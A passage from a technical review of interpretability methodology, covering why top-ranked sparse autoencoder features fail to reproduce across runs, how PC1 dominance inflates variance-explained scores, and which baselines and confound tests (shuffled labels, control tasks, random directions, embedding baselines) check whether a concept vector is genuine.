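
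To rank features by importance, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, set one feature's activity to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The most important features were less likely than random ones to reappear in another run, although features that matter to the model ought to recur. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. Across GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, 43.5–48 of the top 50 were unmatched, compared with 19–27 for a random 50.

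The two Llama models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, showed the reverse, with only 4–7 of the top 50 unmatched.

The problem affects only the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 46% of the top 150 features and 60% of the top 300 recurred, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. But researchers often pick features from the top of such a ranking, for example when tracing which features produce a behaviour.

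### How several features can share PC1

Suppose a token in the toy model lies 100 units above the mean on axis 1. One feature along (1, 0, 0) with an activity of 100 would reconstruct it. Two features along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) with activities of 83.3 each would too, because their axis 1 components add up to 100 and their style components cancel. Another training run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Both pairs reconstruct the token perfectly, yet no feature in one pair has a cosine above 0.36 with a feature in the other. TopK limits only how many features are active, so the loss does not favor either pair or the single aligned feature.

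Delisle and Tan prove that a signal along one direction has infinitely many exact reconstructions of this kind, and they call the partly aligned features tiles. Setting one tile of the first pair to zero leaves (50, −66.7, 0), which halves the token's displacement and adds a large false style component. Removing both tiles would create no style error. Removing one tile alone can therefore cause great damage just because nothing cancels its partner's style component.

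Tiles can also be mistaken for concept directions. The tile (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.8 with the concept axis, although its activity depends only on axis 1. A researcher who searched the dictionary for directions similar to a concept vector might well choose it. It would respond to generic variation if used as a detector, and would add generic variation along with the concept if used as a steering vector.

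In the real dictionaries, the tiles have a squared cosine with PC1 of at least 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, and at most 2.6% of them recur. Each model has 38–106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, but they account for 2–66 times their proportional share of total ablation damage. Features almost parallel to PC1 recur in every run, but half of the ten dictionaries have none.

Two measurements support the cancellation explanation. In the first, Delisle and Tan took groups of features aligned with PC1, added up the squared lengths of their contributions outside PC1, and divided by the squared length of the combined contribution. Random groups gave ratios of 0.89–0.99, which means hardly any cancellation, while the aligned groups gave ratios from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the second, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1. In the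 five most affected models, this did 78–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, so the loss of PC1 can't be the main cause.

The ranking also depends on what replaces the feature's activity. Without changing the SAE, Delisle and Tan replaced each nonzero activity with another of the feature's own nonzero values, and 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred. Only 27.5% recurred in Pythia-1.4B, so gentler ablation does not fix the problem in every model.

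### Why the reported error is too low

The usual quality score for an SAE is the share of variance it explains. Let F be the unexplained share, F₁ the unexplained share of the variance along PC1, and F_out the unexplained share of the variance outside it. Errors along PC1 are perpendicular to errors outside it, so their squared lengths add. If PC1 holds a fraction w of the variance, then

F = w·F₁ + (1 − w)·F_out

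SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, because that reduces the loss the most. In the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained, errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

F_out ≈ F / (1 − w)

so the reported error is too low by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). The measured factors agreed with this formula to within 0.2%.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance in the test text, leaving 0.112% for everything else. The SAE fails to explain 0.037% of the total variance, so it appears to explain 99.96%. But it misses about a third of the variance outside PC1 (0.037/0.112 ≈ 0.33), so the reported error is too low by a factor of about 890.

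The corrected figure is still an average, so it can be high even when the SAE misses a concept. In the toy model, an SAE that reconstructed axis 1 and style perfectly but did not capture the concept at all would leave 1 of the 105 units of variance unexplained. It would score 99% overall, or 80% outside PC1.

The length of the test passages can also make the total unexplained share misleading. For a public Pythia-160M dictionary, this share rose from 2.4% with 128-token passages to 11.9% with 2,049-token passages because PC1 accounted for much less of the variance in the longer passages. The dictionary's error outside PC1 fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

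Many public dictionaries mostly avoid this problem because of how their developers prepared the data. The median ratio of the error outside PC1 to the total error was 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, it was 98.8 over all tokens. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, it fell to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. Qwen Scope's developers had also excluded such activations from training. At layer 7, the reconstructions over all tokens were worse than predicting the mean, so researchers who use this dictionary should leave out the tokens with extreme activations.

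### Repairing the dictionary or the ranking

The most thorough remedy that Delisle and Tan tested is to keep PC1 out of the SAE altogether, which they call bypass:

1. Subtract the mean from each activation and remove the part along PC1.
2. Train the SAE to rebuild what is left.
3. Add the mean and the removed part back to the SAE's output before the model continues.

The model still receives the PC1 signal that its attention sinks depend on, but no feature has to represent it. A remedy that takes much less compute is to keep the existing SAE and exclude from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes 0.7–3.9% of the active features. The table shows the percentage of features with a match in another run.

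| Model | Whole dictionary | Whole dictionary, bypass | Top 50 | Top 50, bypass | Top 50, aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 44.3 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 46.5 | 13.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 58.7 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 61.1 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 68.0 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
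| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 61.4 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 60.6 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |

Both remedies make the top-ranked features much more reproducible, but neither makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With bypass, 32–56% of all features still have no match, so PC1 can't be the main reason SAE features vary between runs. Removing more components didn't help much. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, removing PC1 alone raised the top-50 rate from 4% to 86%, and removing between 2 and 50 components gave 74–90%.

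Bypass also improves the reconstruction, whereas excluding features from a ranking leaves it unchanged. The error outside PC1 fell by 0.8–4.9% in eight of the nine models in the table and by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Bypass helps partly because a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features to represent PC1 on massive-activation tokens.

Bypass made automatic descriptions of the top 100 features more accurate in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models tested, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For trained classifiers with 20 features as input, it changed average accuracy on sentiment, topic and emotion by less than one percentage point in every model. Bypass may therefore help a lot when researchers pick features by ablation damage, but little when they use labelled texts.

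Delisle and Tan tested the second case with a simple grammatical concept, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They chose five features from each top 50 and copied their activities from a sentence whose subject had the other number. An edit counted as a success if it made the model switch between "is" and "are" and a control edit, copied from a sentence in which only another noun had changed, did not. In Pythia-1.4B, edits using the standard top 50 never succeeded. The success rate rose to 31.9% with aligned features excluded and 37.5% with bypass. The gains were smaller in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, at 2–9%, and all three rankings failed in Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2-2B, where the standard ranking was already sound, the success rate was 64–65% with all three rankings.

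A third remedy adds a penalty on the sum of feature activities, a term that TopK SAEs normally leave out. In the toy example, the two tiles need a total activity of 167 to rebuild the token, while a single aligned feature needs only 100, so the penalty favours the aligned feature. Adding the penalty in GPT-2 raised the top-50 rate from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in reconstruction. SAEs that use this penalty instead of TopK had top-50 rates of 95–100% in all eight models tested.

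In GPT-2, the penalty made features partly aligned with PC1 reproducible, but many of them still mixed PC1 with something else. These partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, and their number per dictionary grew from 65 to about 1,300. In Pythia-1.4B, a very strong penalty raised the match rate of the whole dictionary to 93%, but the SAE failed to capture more than half of the variance outside PC1.

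When the first token causes the problem, an even simpler fix is to leave the first position out of the loss used for the ranking. This raised GPT-2's top-50 rate from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

### Dictionaries from models that have learned nothing

Removing PC1 does not show that the remaining features represent anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) kept the text, architecture and SAE training the same and changed only the model's weights. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to the same models before training and to versions with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a further control, they replaced every token's input vector with newly sampled noise.

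A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict where the features were active. In the largest model, the scores for random and trained weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The scores for random and trained weights were further apart in the smallest models. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

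The likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which word it received. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in models with random weights, where most features responded to one or a few tokens. A "fear" feature that is active only on the word "afraid" could therefore exist in a model that has learned nothing about fear. A wide spread doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept either, because the noise control also had a wide spread.

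### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, while training adjusts the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and never change, while training adjusts the activity thresholds and the feature directions.
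- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the feature directions start out random, and each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The table compares them with fully trained SAEs at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a labelled concept. The causal editing score measures whether swapping feature activities changes one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

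| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The rows use somewhat different SAE types and numbers of active features.)

The probing row matters most for detection. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A feature with a random decoder direction can therefore be a good detector, because detection uses the encoder. That direction would still be useless for steering, so a detection score can't justify using a feature's decoder direction as a concept vector.

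The soft-frozen results look the most damaging but are the hardest to interpret. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with a random vector can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and this leaves plenty of room for learning. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so learned directions contribute something. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

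Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the true directions are known. They generated activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE types they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones, so an SAE may not have a feature for a rare concept.

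### Training the same dictionary twice

The seed comparison holds the most fixed, since the SAEs share the model, the text and all the training settings and differ only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also kept the order of the training data fixed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

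By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features in Pythia-160M, and 30% of their 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for the same layer of Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Match rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) lists three measures, from the average best cosine to the strict rule Paulo and Belrose used. Delisle and Tan compared only decoder directions and used much smaller dictionaries, so their higher rates don't mean SAEs have become more reliable.

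An unmatched feature can still be meaningful. One in Pythia-160M responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable features tend to lie in subspaces that recur across runs, so different runs may divide the same region of activation space in different ways. This suggests using several related features together for a concept vector when no single one recurs.

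Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features account for most of a dictionary's reconstruction and prediction performance, while single unstable features have little effect. This is consistent with the top 50 being unstable, because tiles make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence across whole dictionaries.

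When a second training run isn't practical, statistics from a single run can help predict which features are stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six such statistics and reached an AUROC of 0.869. Stability also depended heavily on how many features were active per token. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active and 56% with 128, but almost none were with 256.

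The baselines answer different questions, so passing one says little about the others.

| Baseline | Held fixed | Changed | What it means if the real feature does no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | text, architecture, SAE training | the model's weights | the score could come from the words in the text |
| Frozen decoder | model, text, trained encoder | feature directions | the score is no evidence that the direction is right |
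| Frozen encoder | model, text, trained decoder | encoder weights | the score does not require a learned detector |

A feature fails the second-seed check if it has no match in a dictionary trained from a different seed. Its direction then depends partly on the starting weights, though the subspace around it may still appear in both dictionaries.

### Checks before trusting a single feature

1. Compute PC1's share w on the tokens that will be used, and divide the SAE's unexplained variance by 1 − w. If the result is large, the concept may be in the part that the SAE misses.
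2. Compute the squared cosine between the feature's decoder direction and PC1. If it is 0.01 or more, check whether the feature is active mainly on first tokens or on unusually long activations.
3. If ablation damage was the reason for choosing the feature, repeat the ranking without those tokens and without PC1-aligned features.
4. Look for the feature in an SAE trained with another seed, comparing both encoder weights and decoder directions.
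5. List the tokens on which the feature is active. If one or two words dominate, try texts that express the concept in other words.
6. Repeat the whole selection, with the same labelled texts, on a dictionary with frozen random directions and on one from a randomised model. The real feature should score clearly higher than the best feature from either.

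## Testing whether the direction detects the concept or its confounds

Measuring how well a concept vector separates texts with the concept from texts without it can favor the wrong vector, because differences other than the concept can raise the score. In the running example, the whitened vector (0.02, 1, 3) has a separation score of 3.61 on the original texts, while the pure concept axis has only 3.00, because the whitened vector also uses the difference in style.

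Suppose a researcher now collects two new test sets. In the style-matched set, the texts without the concept have the same average style as the texts with it, so the means are (52, 4, 3) and (50, 4, 0) and differ by (2, 0, 3). In the swapped set, the texts with the concept are plain and the texts without it are ornate, so the means differ by (2, −4, 3). A vector's score is its dot product with this difference, divided by the standard deviation of its dot products with neutral texts. For the whitened vector, that standard deviation is

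√(0.02²·100 + 1²·4 + 3²·1) = √13.04 ≈ 3.61

Its dot products with the original, style-matched and swapped differences are 13.04, 9.04 and 5.04, which gives the scores in the third row.

| Vector | Original texts | Style-matched texts | Swapped styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of means, (2, 4, 3) | 1.33 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| Axis 1 removed, (0, 4, 3) | 2.93 | 1.05 | −0.82 |
| Whitened, (0.02, 1, 3) | 3.61 | 2.50 | 1.40 |
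| Style axis, (0, 1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| Concept axis, (0, 0, 1) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

On the style-matched texts, the whitened vector's weight on style still adds noise but no longer adds to the gap, so the pure axis performs better. When the styles are swapped, the vector without axis 1 ranks texts without the concept above texts with it, although it performed nearly as well as the pure axis on the original texts.

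The reversal occurs only if style still varies within the matched set. If every test text had the same style, the weight on style would add no noise, and the whitened vector would score √9.04 ≈ 3.01. A good test set therefore lets the suspected confound vary independently of the concept instead of holding it constant.

Such differences in separation change AUROC only slightly when AUROC is already high. If the projections follow normal distributions with equal variance, separation scores of 3.61, 3.00 and 2.50 correspond to AUROCs of 0.995, 0.983 and 0.962.

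### What each test can detect

| Test | Contaminant it exposes | A faulty vector can still pass if it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts from the same source | sampling noise and overfitting | a confound that runs through the whole source |
| Texts from another source | the habits of one author or generator | a confound common to both sources |
| Texts matched on a suspected confound | that confound | a confound nobody suspected |
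| Rival concepts | content that related concepts share | the concept's typical topics |
| Texts without the concept's keywords | a few telltale words | the remaining vocabulary |
| Shuffled labels | sampling noise, and a classifier's ability to memorise | any real difference between the two sets |
| The same vector computed from input embeddings | vocabulary of any kind | a confound that depends on context, such as genre |

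The direction should at least be tested on held-out texts, because with 4,096 dimensions and 500 texts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if their labels are random. Matched pairs and stories from the same outline should not be divided between the training and held-out sets. Otherwise the classifier can rely on characters or plots that appear in both.

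Text from a new source is a harder test of a direction. Hollowell recounts that Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a logistic-regression probe to identify a character's long-term emotional state. On natural documents, the probe's readings were very low, and the passages that scored highest had little discernible emotional content. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting.

Hollowell also compared the 171 emotion vectors in Gemma with natural text. Each vector's projections were between 1.01 and 3.86 standard deviations higher on stories about its own emotion than on natural text, but some gap was inevitable because the vectors came from those same stories.

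If a vector fails on texts from a new source, it may have been detecting a confound, or the new source may express the concept differently. Computing a second vector from the new source helps distinguish these explanations. If neither vector works on the other's texts, the two vectors probably have little in common beyond the concept's name. If one transfers much better than the other, it is the better candidate for the concept direction.

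### Matched texts and rival concepts

The classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained to recognise harmful requests passed the held-out test but failed on harmless prompts with the same grammar.

Sofroniew and colleagues had more success with sentences in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, and the dose ranges from safe to dangerous. The emotion vectors' projections, measured just before the assistant's reply, changed with the dose. Topic, style and length were almost constant, so they can't explain the change. Such a test also needs sentences in which a higher number is good news, because otherwise a direction that merely represents large numbers would pass.

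Testing against rival concepts matters most when the reference texts were neutral, because the vector then includes what all emotional stories share. In the earlier example where any two such emotion vectors had a cosine of 0.8, the fear vector would separate fear from neutral text very well but respond to anger 80% as strongly as to fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors on twelve everyday scenarios, such as the death of a dog or a daughter's first steps. The vectors generally responded most to the scenarios written for them, but the "loving" vector responded to all twelve. The researchers suggest this is because the assistant tends to answer such messages with empathy. If so, the vector partly represents the coming reply, and using it to detect love in the user's message would be a mistake.

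### Emotion without emotion words

An emotion vector might respond only to emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested this with 96 vignettes that convey an emotion only through a situation. In one, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photo and a small urn stand across from it. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote four vignettes on each of three topics for each of eight emotions, along with 96 neutral texts on the same topics.

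Keeman trained linear classifiers on activations from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The classifiers separated emotional from neutral vignettes with an AUROC of 0.999–1.000, and reached this level within the first 9–38% of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart in the vignettes was harder, with an AUROC of 0.933–0.989, compared with 0.999–1.000 on 80 crowdsourced texts that contained emotion words. The AUROC was lower on the vignettes by 5–7% in the smallest models and 1–2% in the larger ones.

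The near-perfect binary result could mean that the classifiers detected vivid writing rather than emotion, since the neutral texts were comparatively flat. Keeman therefore wrote 24 vivid neutral texts about subjects such as watchmaking and cave formations, and tested one model's classifier on them. It classified none as emotional, and the average probability it assigned to emotion was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. At the first layer measured, the average was 0.32 and some texts scored above 0.5, so the classifier confused vivid writing with emotion much less at later layers.

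This makes vividness an unlikely explanation, but the vivid texts also contained no personal relationships, urgency or danger, so the classifier could be detecting that something important is happening to a person. Keeman defines the binary ability as detecting "emotional significance", which is close to this. But for a vector meant to represent emotion itself, better neutral texts would describe people calmly handling serious situations, such as a surgeon performing a routine operation.

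The eight-way drop may also partly reflect author and genre, which differ between the two sets of texts. Rewriting the same texts with and without emotion words would isolate the effect of the keywords. Still, classifiers trained on the vignettes transferred better to the keyword texts (0.92–0.96) than keyword-trained classifiers did to the vignettes (0.81–0.94), as we would expect if the keyword-trained classifiers had partly learned the words.

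Topic and vocabulary remain possible explanations. Keeman ran 48 tests of whether vignettes about one emotion resemble each other across topics, and none was significant after correction. The tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so their results are weak evidence either way. The keyword check used fixed lists of about 20–25 terms per emotion, which would miss a word like "urn". Training a word-count classifier on vignettes about some topics and testing it on vignettes about others would check for both problems.

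### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A researcher can estimate what vector chance would produce by pooling the texts, assigning the labels at random, recomputing the vector and repeating. In the toy model with 50 texts per side, a shuffled vector has a typical length of about 2.1, and on average about 90% of its squared length lies on the noisy axis 1. The real vector has a length of 5.39, so it clearly isn't due to chance. But a vector made only of the style difference, with a length of 4, would also pass this test, because shuffling the labels removes systematic differences in both style and concept between the two groups.

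The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value the test can produce. For 171 emotions, the usual Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, requires a p-value below 0.05/171 ≈ 0.0003. The test can't produce a p-value that small with fewer than about 3,400 shuffles.

Control tasks are a related method for trained classifiers, which might memorise answers instead of reading them from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for part-of-speech tagging, where a classifier labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag everywhere it appeared. A classifier can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

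The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger classifier gained only 0.1 points on the real task while becoming far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Selectivity can change which layer looks best. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

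Control tasks have a weakness, because accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as on the classifier. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting reached 74.5% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain no information about random tags. They contain it indirectly, since they identify the word and the word determines the tag.

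*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike the real one. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best way to solve the random task is to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that also reflects how hard the labels are to learn from the activations, and reports that this measure requires less tuning of the classifier.

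A classifier can have high selectivity even if it detects only a confound. One that uses only style would do well on the real labels of the toy texts and no better than chance on random labels. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but that inference is too strong for concept vectors.

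Shuffling labels within groups can control for a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Activations from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

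The same method would work for style. If 90% of the concept texts are ornate and 90% of the others are plain, one can shuffle the concept labels separately within the ornate texts and within the plain texts. Vectors computed from the shuffled labels keep the style difference, so the real vector has to do better than these vectors. The method fails if every ornate text has the concept and no plain text does, because shuffling then changes nothing.

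### Random comparison sets for concept activation vectors

Research on image classifiers also uses chance baselines. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. They called the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. Their TCAV score is the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along this vector raises the model's score for that class. TCAV measures the concept's influence on the output, but it raises the same statistical problem as detection.

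Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues trained each concept's vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5. For rival concepts, they also trained relative vectors, such as one for stripes against a mixture of dots and meshes.

Repeating the training with new random images protects against an unlucky choice of those images, but not against a confound in the concept images, because every run uses the same concept images. If all the striped objects were outdoors, all 500 vectors would partly represent outdoor scenes, and their agreement would make the result look more convincing.

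The t-test also produced far too many false positives. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) applied it to pairs that should be unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks, and found a significant influence in every layer tested. The paper compared the t-test with two other tests, one using random directions and one using vectors from shuffled labels. It also tried a second score, which measures how much the output changes after a larger step along the vector. The table gives the false positive rates for sharks before correction for multiple tests.

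| Test | Original TCAV score | Larger-step score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

The false positives disappeared when the test used shuffled labels, the larger-step score and a correction for multiple tests. Random directions probably did worse because they spread evenly over all dimensions, whereas shuffled-label vectors come from real activations and so contain the same high-variance directions as the concept vector. It is not certain that the model ignores texture when it recognises sharks, but a method that always finds an influence is not informative.

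*Explaining Explainability* (2024) replaces the assumed chance level of 0.5 with one measured using vectors trained to separate one random set from another. The measured level is often very close to 0.5, so this change alone would not fix the test's leniency.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance of the vectors falls roughly as 1/N with N random images, including when the vectors are differences of means. The TCAV score can still fluctuate as N grows, because it depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity to the concept, which flips easily when the sensitivity is near zero.

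### How much is already in the input embeddings

The average input embedding of a text depends only on which tokens it contains and how often, so a concept vector computed from such averages is a vocabulary baseline. The averaging matters because the input embedding at one fixed token, such as the colon before a reply, is the same in every text.

Hollowell computed this baseline for the 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B, using the same stories and steps as for the deeper layers. Much of the structure found at layer 31 was already present in the embeddings. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960 in the embeddings and 0.987 at layer 31. The full table of cosines between emotions in the embeddings had a similarity of 0.882 to the table at layer 31, close to the average of 0.887 for the first twelve layers. Hollowell also sorted the emotions into ten clusters. The clusters at layer 31 vary with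 the random starting point, and those from the embeddings matched them about as well as the least similar layer 31 runs matched each other.

The stories rarely if ever name their emotion, so this structure must come from other words, such as those for trembling or smiling. The arrangement of emotions at layer 31 is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred anything from context. Arousal is better evidence, because it was only faintly present in the embeddings but correlated strongly with human ratings at layer 31.

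To test a detector, researchers can compute one vector from the embeddings and another from the chosen layer, using the same training texts, and score the same test texts with both. If the two vectors do equally well, the test set can't distinguish a representation of the concept from a list of typical words.

### Top-activating passages

Another common check is to project activations from a large corpus onto a vector and read the passages with the highest projections. Sofroniew and colleagues did this and found passages that illustrated the right emotions. Hollowell repeated the check on 47,274 documents and also recorded which token had the highest projection.

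For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), the token where the projection peaked was a numeral, punctuation, whitespace or a function word. Hollowell treats this as a minimum, because some of the remaining tokens could be irrelevant too. Many of the numerals were the "1" in "NAME_1", which replaces a person's name in one of the datasets. The strongest passages for both "desperate" and "surprised" included a patent for a combustion engine. The projection peaked on the emotion word itself in only 9 of the 148 top documents that contained it.

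These figures are less serious than they look. When Hollowell ran 200 random directions through the same procedure, 66.0% of their peaks were on such tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors, so the problem is partly due to extreme values in general. A model can also store information about a whole phrase at a later comma or name. The peak token is therefore a poor guide to what a vector represents, but the surrounding passage can still be informative.

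The highest projections also can't show whether similar vectors differ. Eight of the ten vectors in Hollowell's joy family peaked on the same token of the same document. For sixteen fear-related vectors, the 320 top passages contained only 72 distinct peaks.

Reading passages that score in the middle of the range as well as at the top gives a fairer picture of what the direction detects, and a random direction is a useful comparison. Sorting texts unrelated to the concept also helps. Kim and colleagues found that the top three pictures of stripes sorted by a vector for "CEO" were pinstripes, and that the top three pictures of neckties sorted by a vector for "model women" showed women. The same method could show whether a fear vector ranks night scenes above day scenes when nobody in them is afraid.

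### Co-activation on natural text

Hollowell also checked whether similar emotion vectors activate on the same tokens in natural text. Over 831,703 tokens, the correlations between the vectors' projections closely matched the vectors' cosine similarities (r = 0.907 over 14,535 pairs). The match barely changed after removing differences between documents (r = 0.895) or the most extreme tokens (r = 0.894).

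Much of this agreement is arithmetic. If Σ is the covariance of the activations, the correlation between projections onto vᵢ and vⱼ is

vᵢᵀΣvⱼ / √(vᵢᵀΣvᵢ · vⱼᵀΣvⱼ)

If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' projections would equal their cosine, whatever the vectors represented. The two opposite toy vectors (2, 4, 3) and (2, 4, −3) have a cosine of 0.38, but their projections have a correlation of 455/473 = 0.96, because both fluctuate with axis 1. A high agreement like Hollowell's therefore suggests that no single noisy direction dominates the cleaned vectors on natural text. To test whether it is also evidence about emotion, one could rotate all 171 vectors together at random, which keeps their cosines, and see how far the agreement falls.

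### Vocabulary readouts

A vocabulary readout multiplies the vector by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector would promote directly. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "sad" vector promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and that the "desperate" vector promoted "urgent" and "bankrupt".

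A sensible list is evidence that the vector contains the concept, but it doesn't show how much else the vector contains. The list includes only the five best matches from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Confounds such as long sentences or a first-person narrator may have no token that names them, so they can make up much of a vector without appearing in the list.

A meaningless list doesn't show that the concept is absent, either. In Gemma, the median rank of an emotion's own word was about 23,700 at layer 22 and 5,400 at layer 23, although the vectors' geometry was already fairly similar to that of later layers. The result also depends on how one computes the readout. Before producing its scores, Gemma rescales the final activation, multiplying some dimensions by as much as 82. This step is designed for complete activations, not for differences of means like the emotion vectors. When Hollowell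 applied it to those vectors, "guilt" dropped out of the top five tokens for "guilty".

Readouts and top passages are most useful for finding possible confounds. If those for a fear vector contain "midnight" and "dark", the next test set should include calm stories set at night and frightening ones set at noon.

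## Testing interventions against random and matched directions

Adding the raw toy vector (2, 4, 3) to an activation moves it further along the style direction than along the concept direction. If the model's answers then change as the researcher hoped, the cause may be the concept part of the vector, the style part, or just the size of the push, since a push that large in almost any direction might have disturbed the model enough to change its answers.

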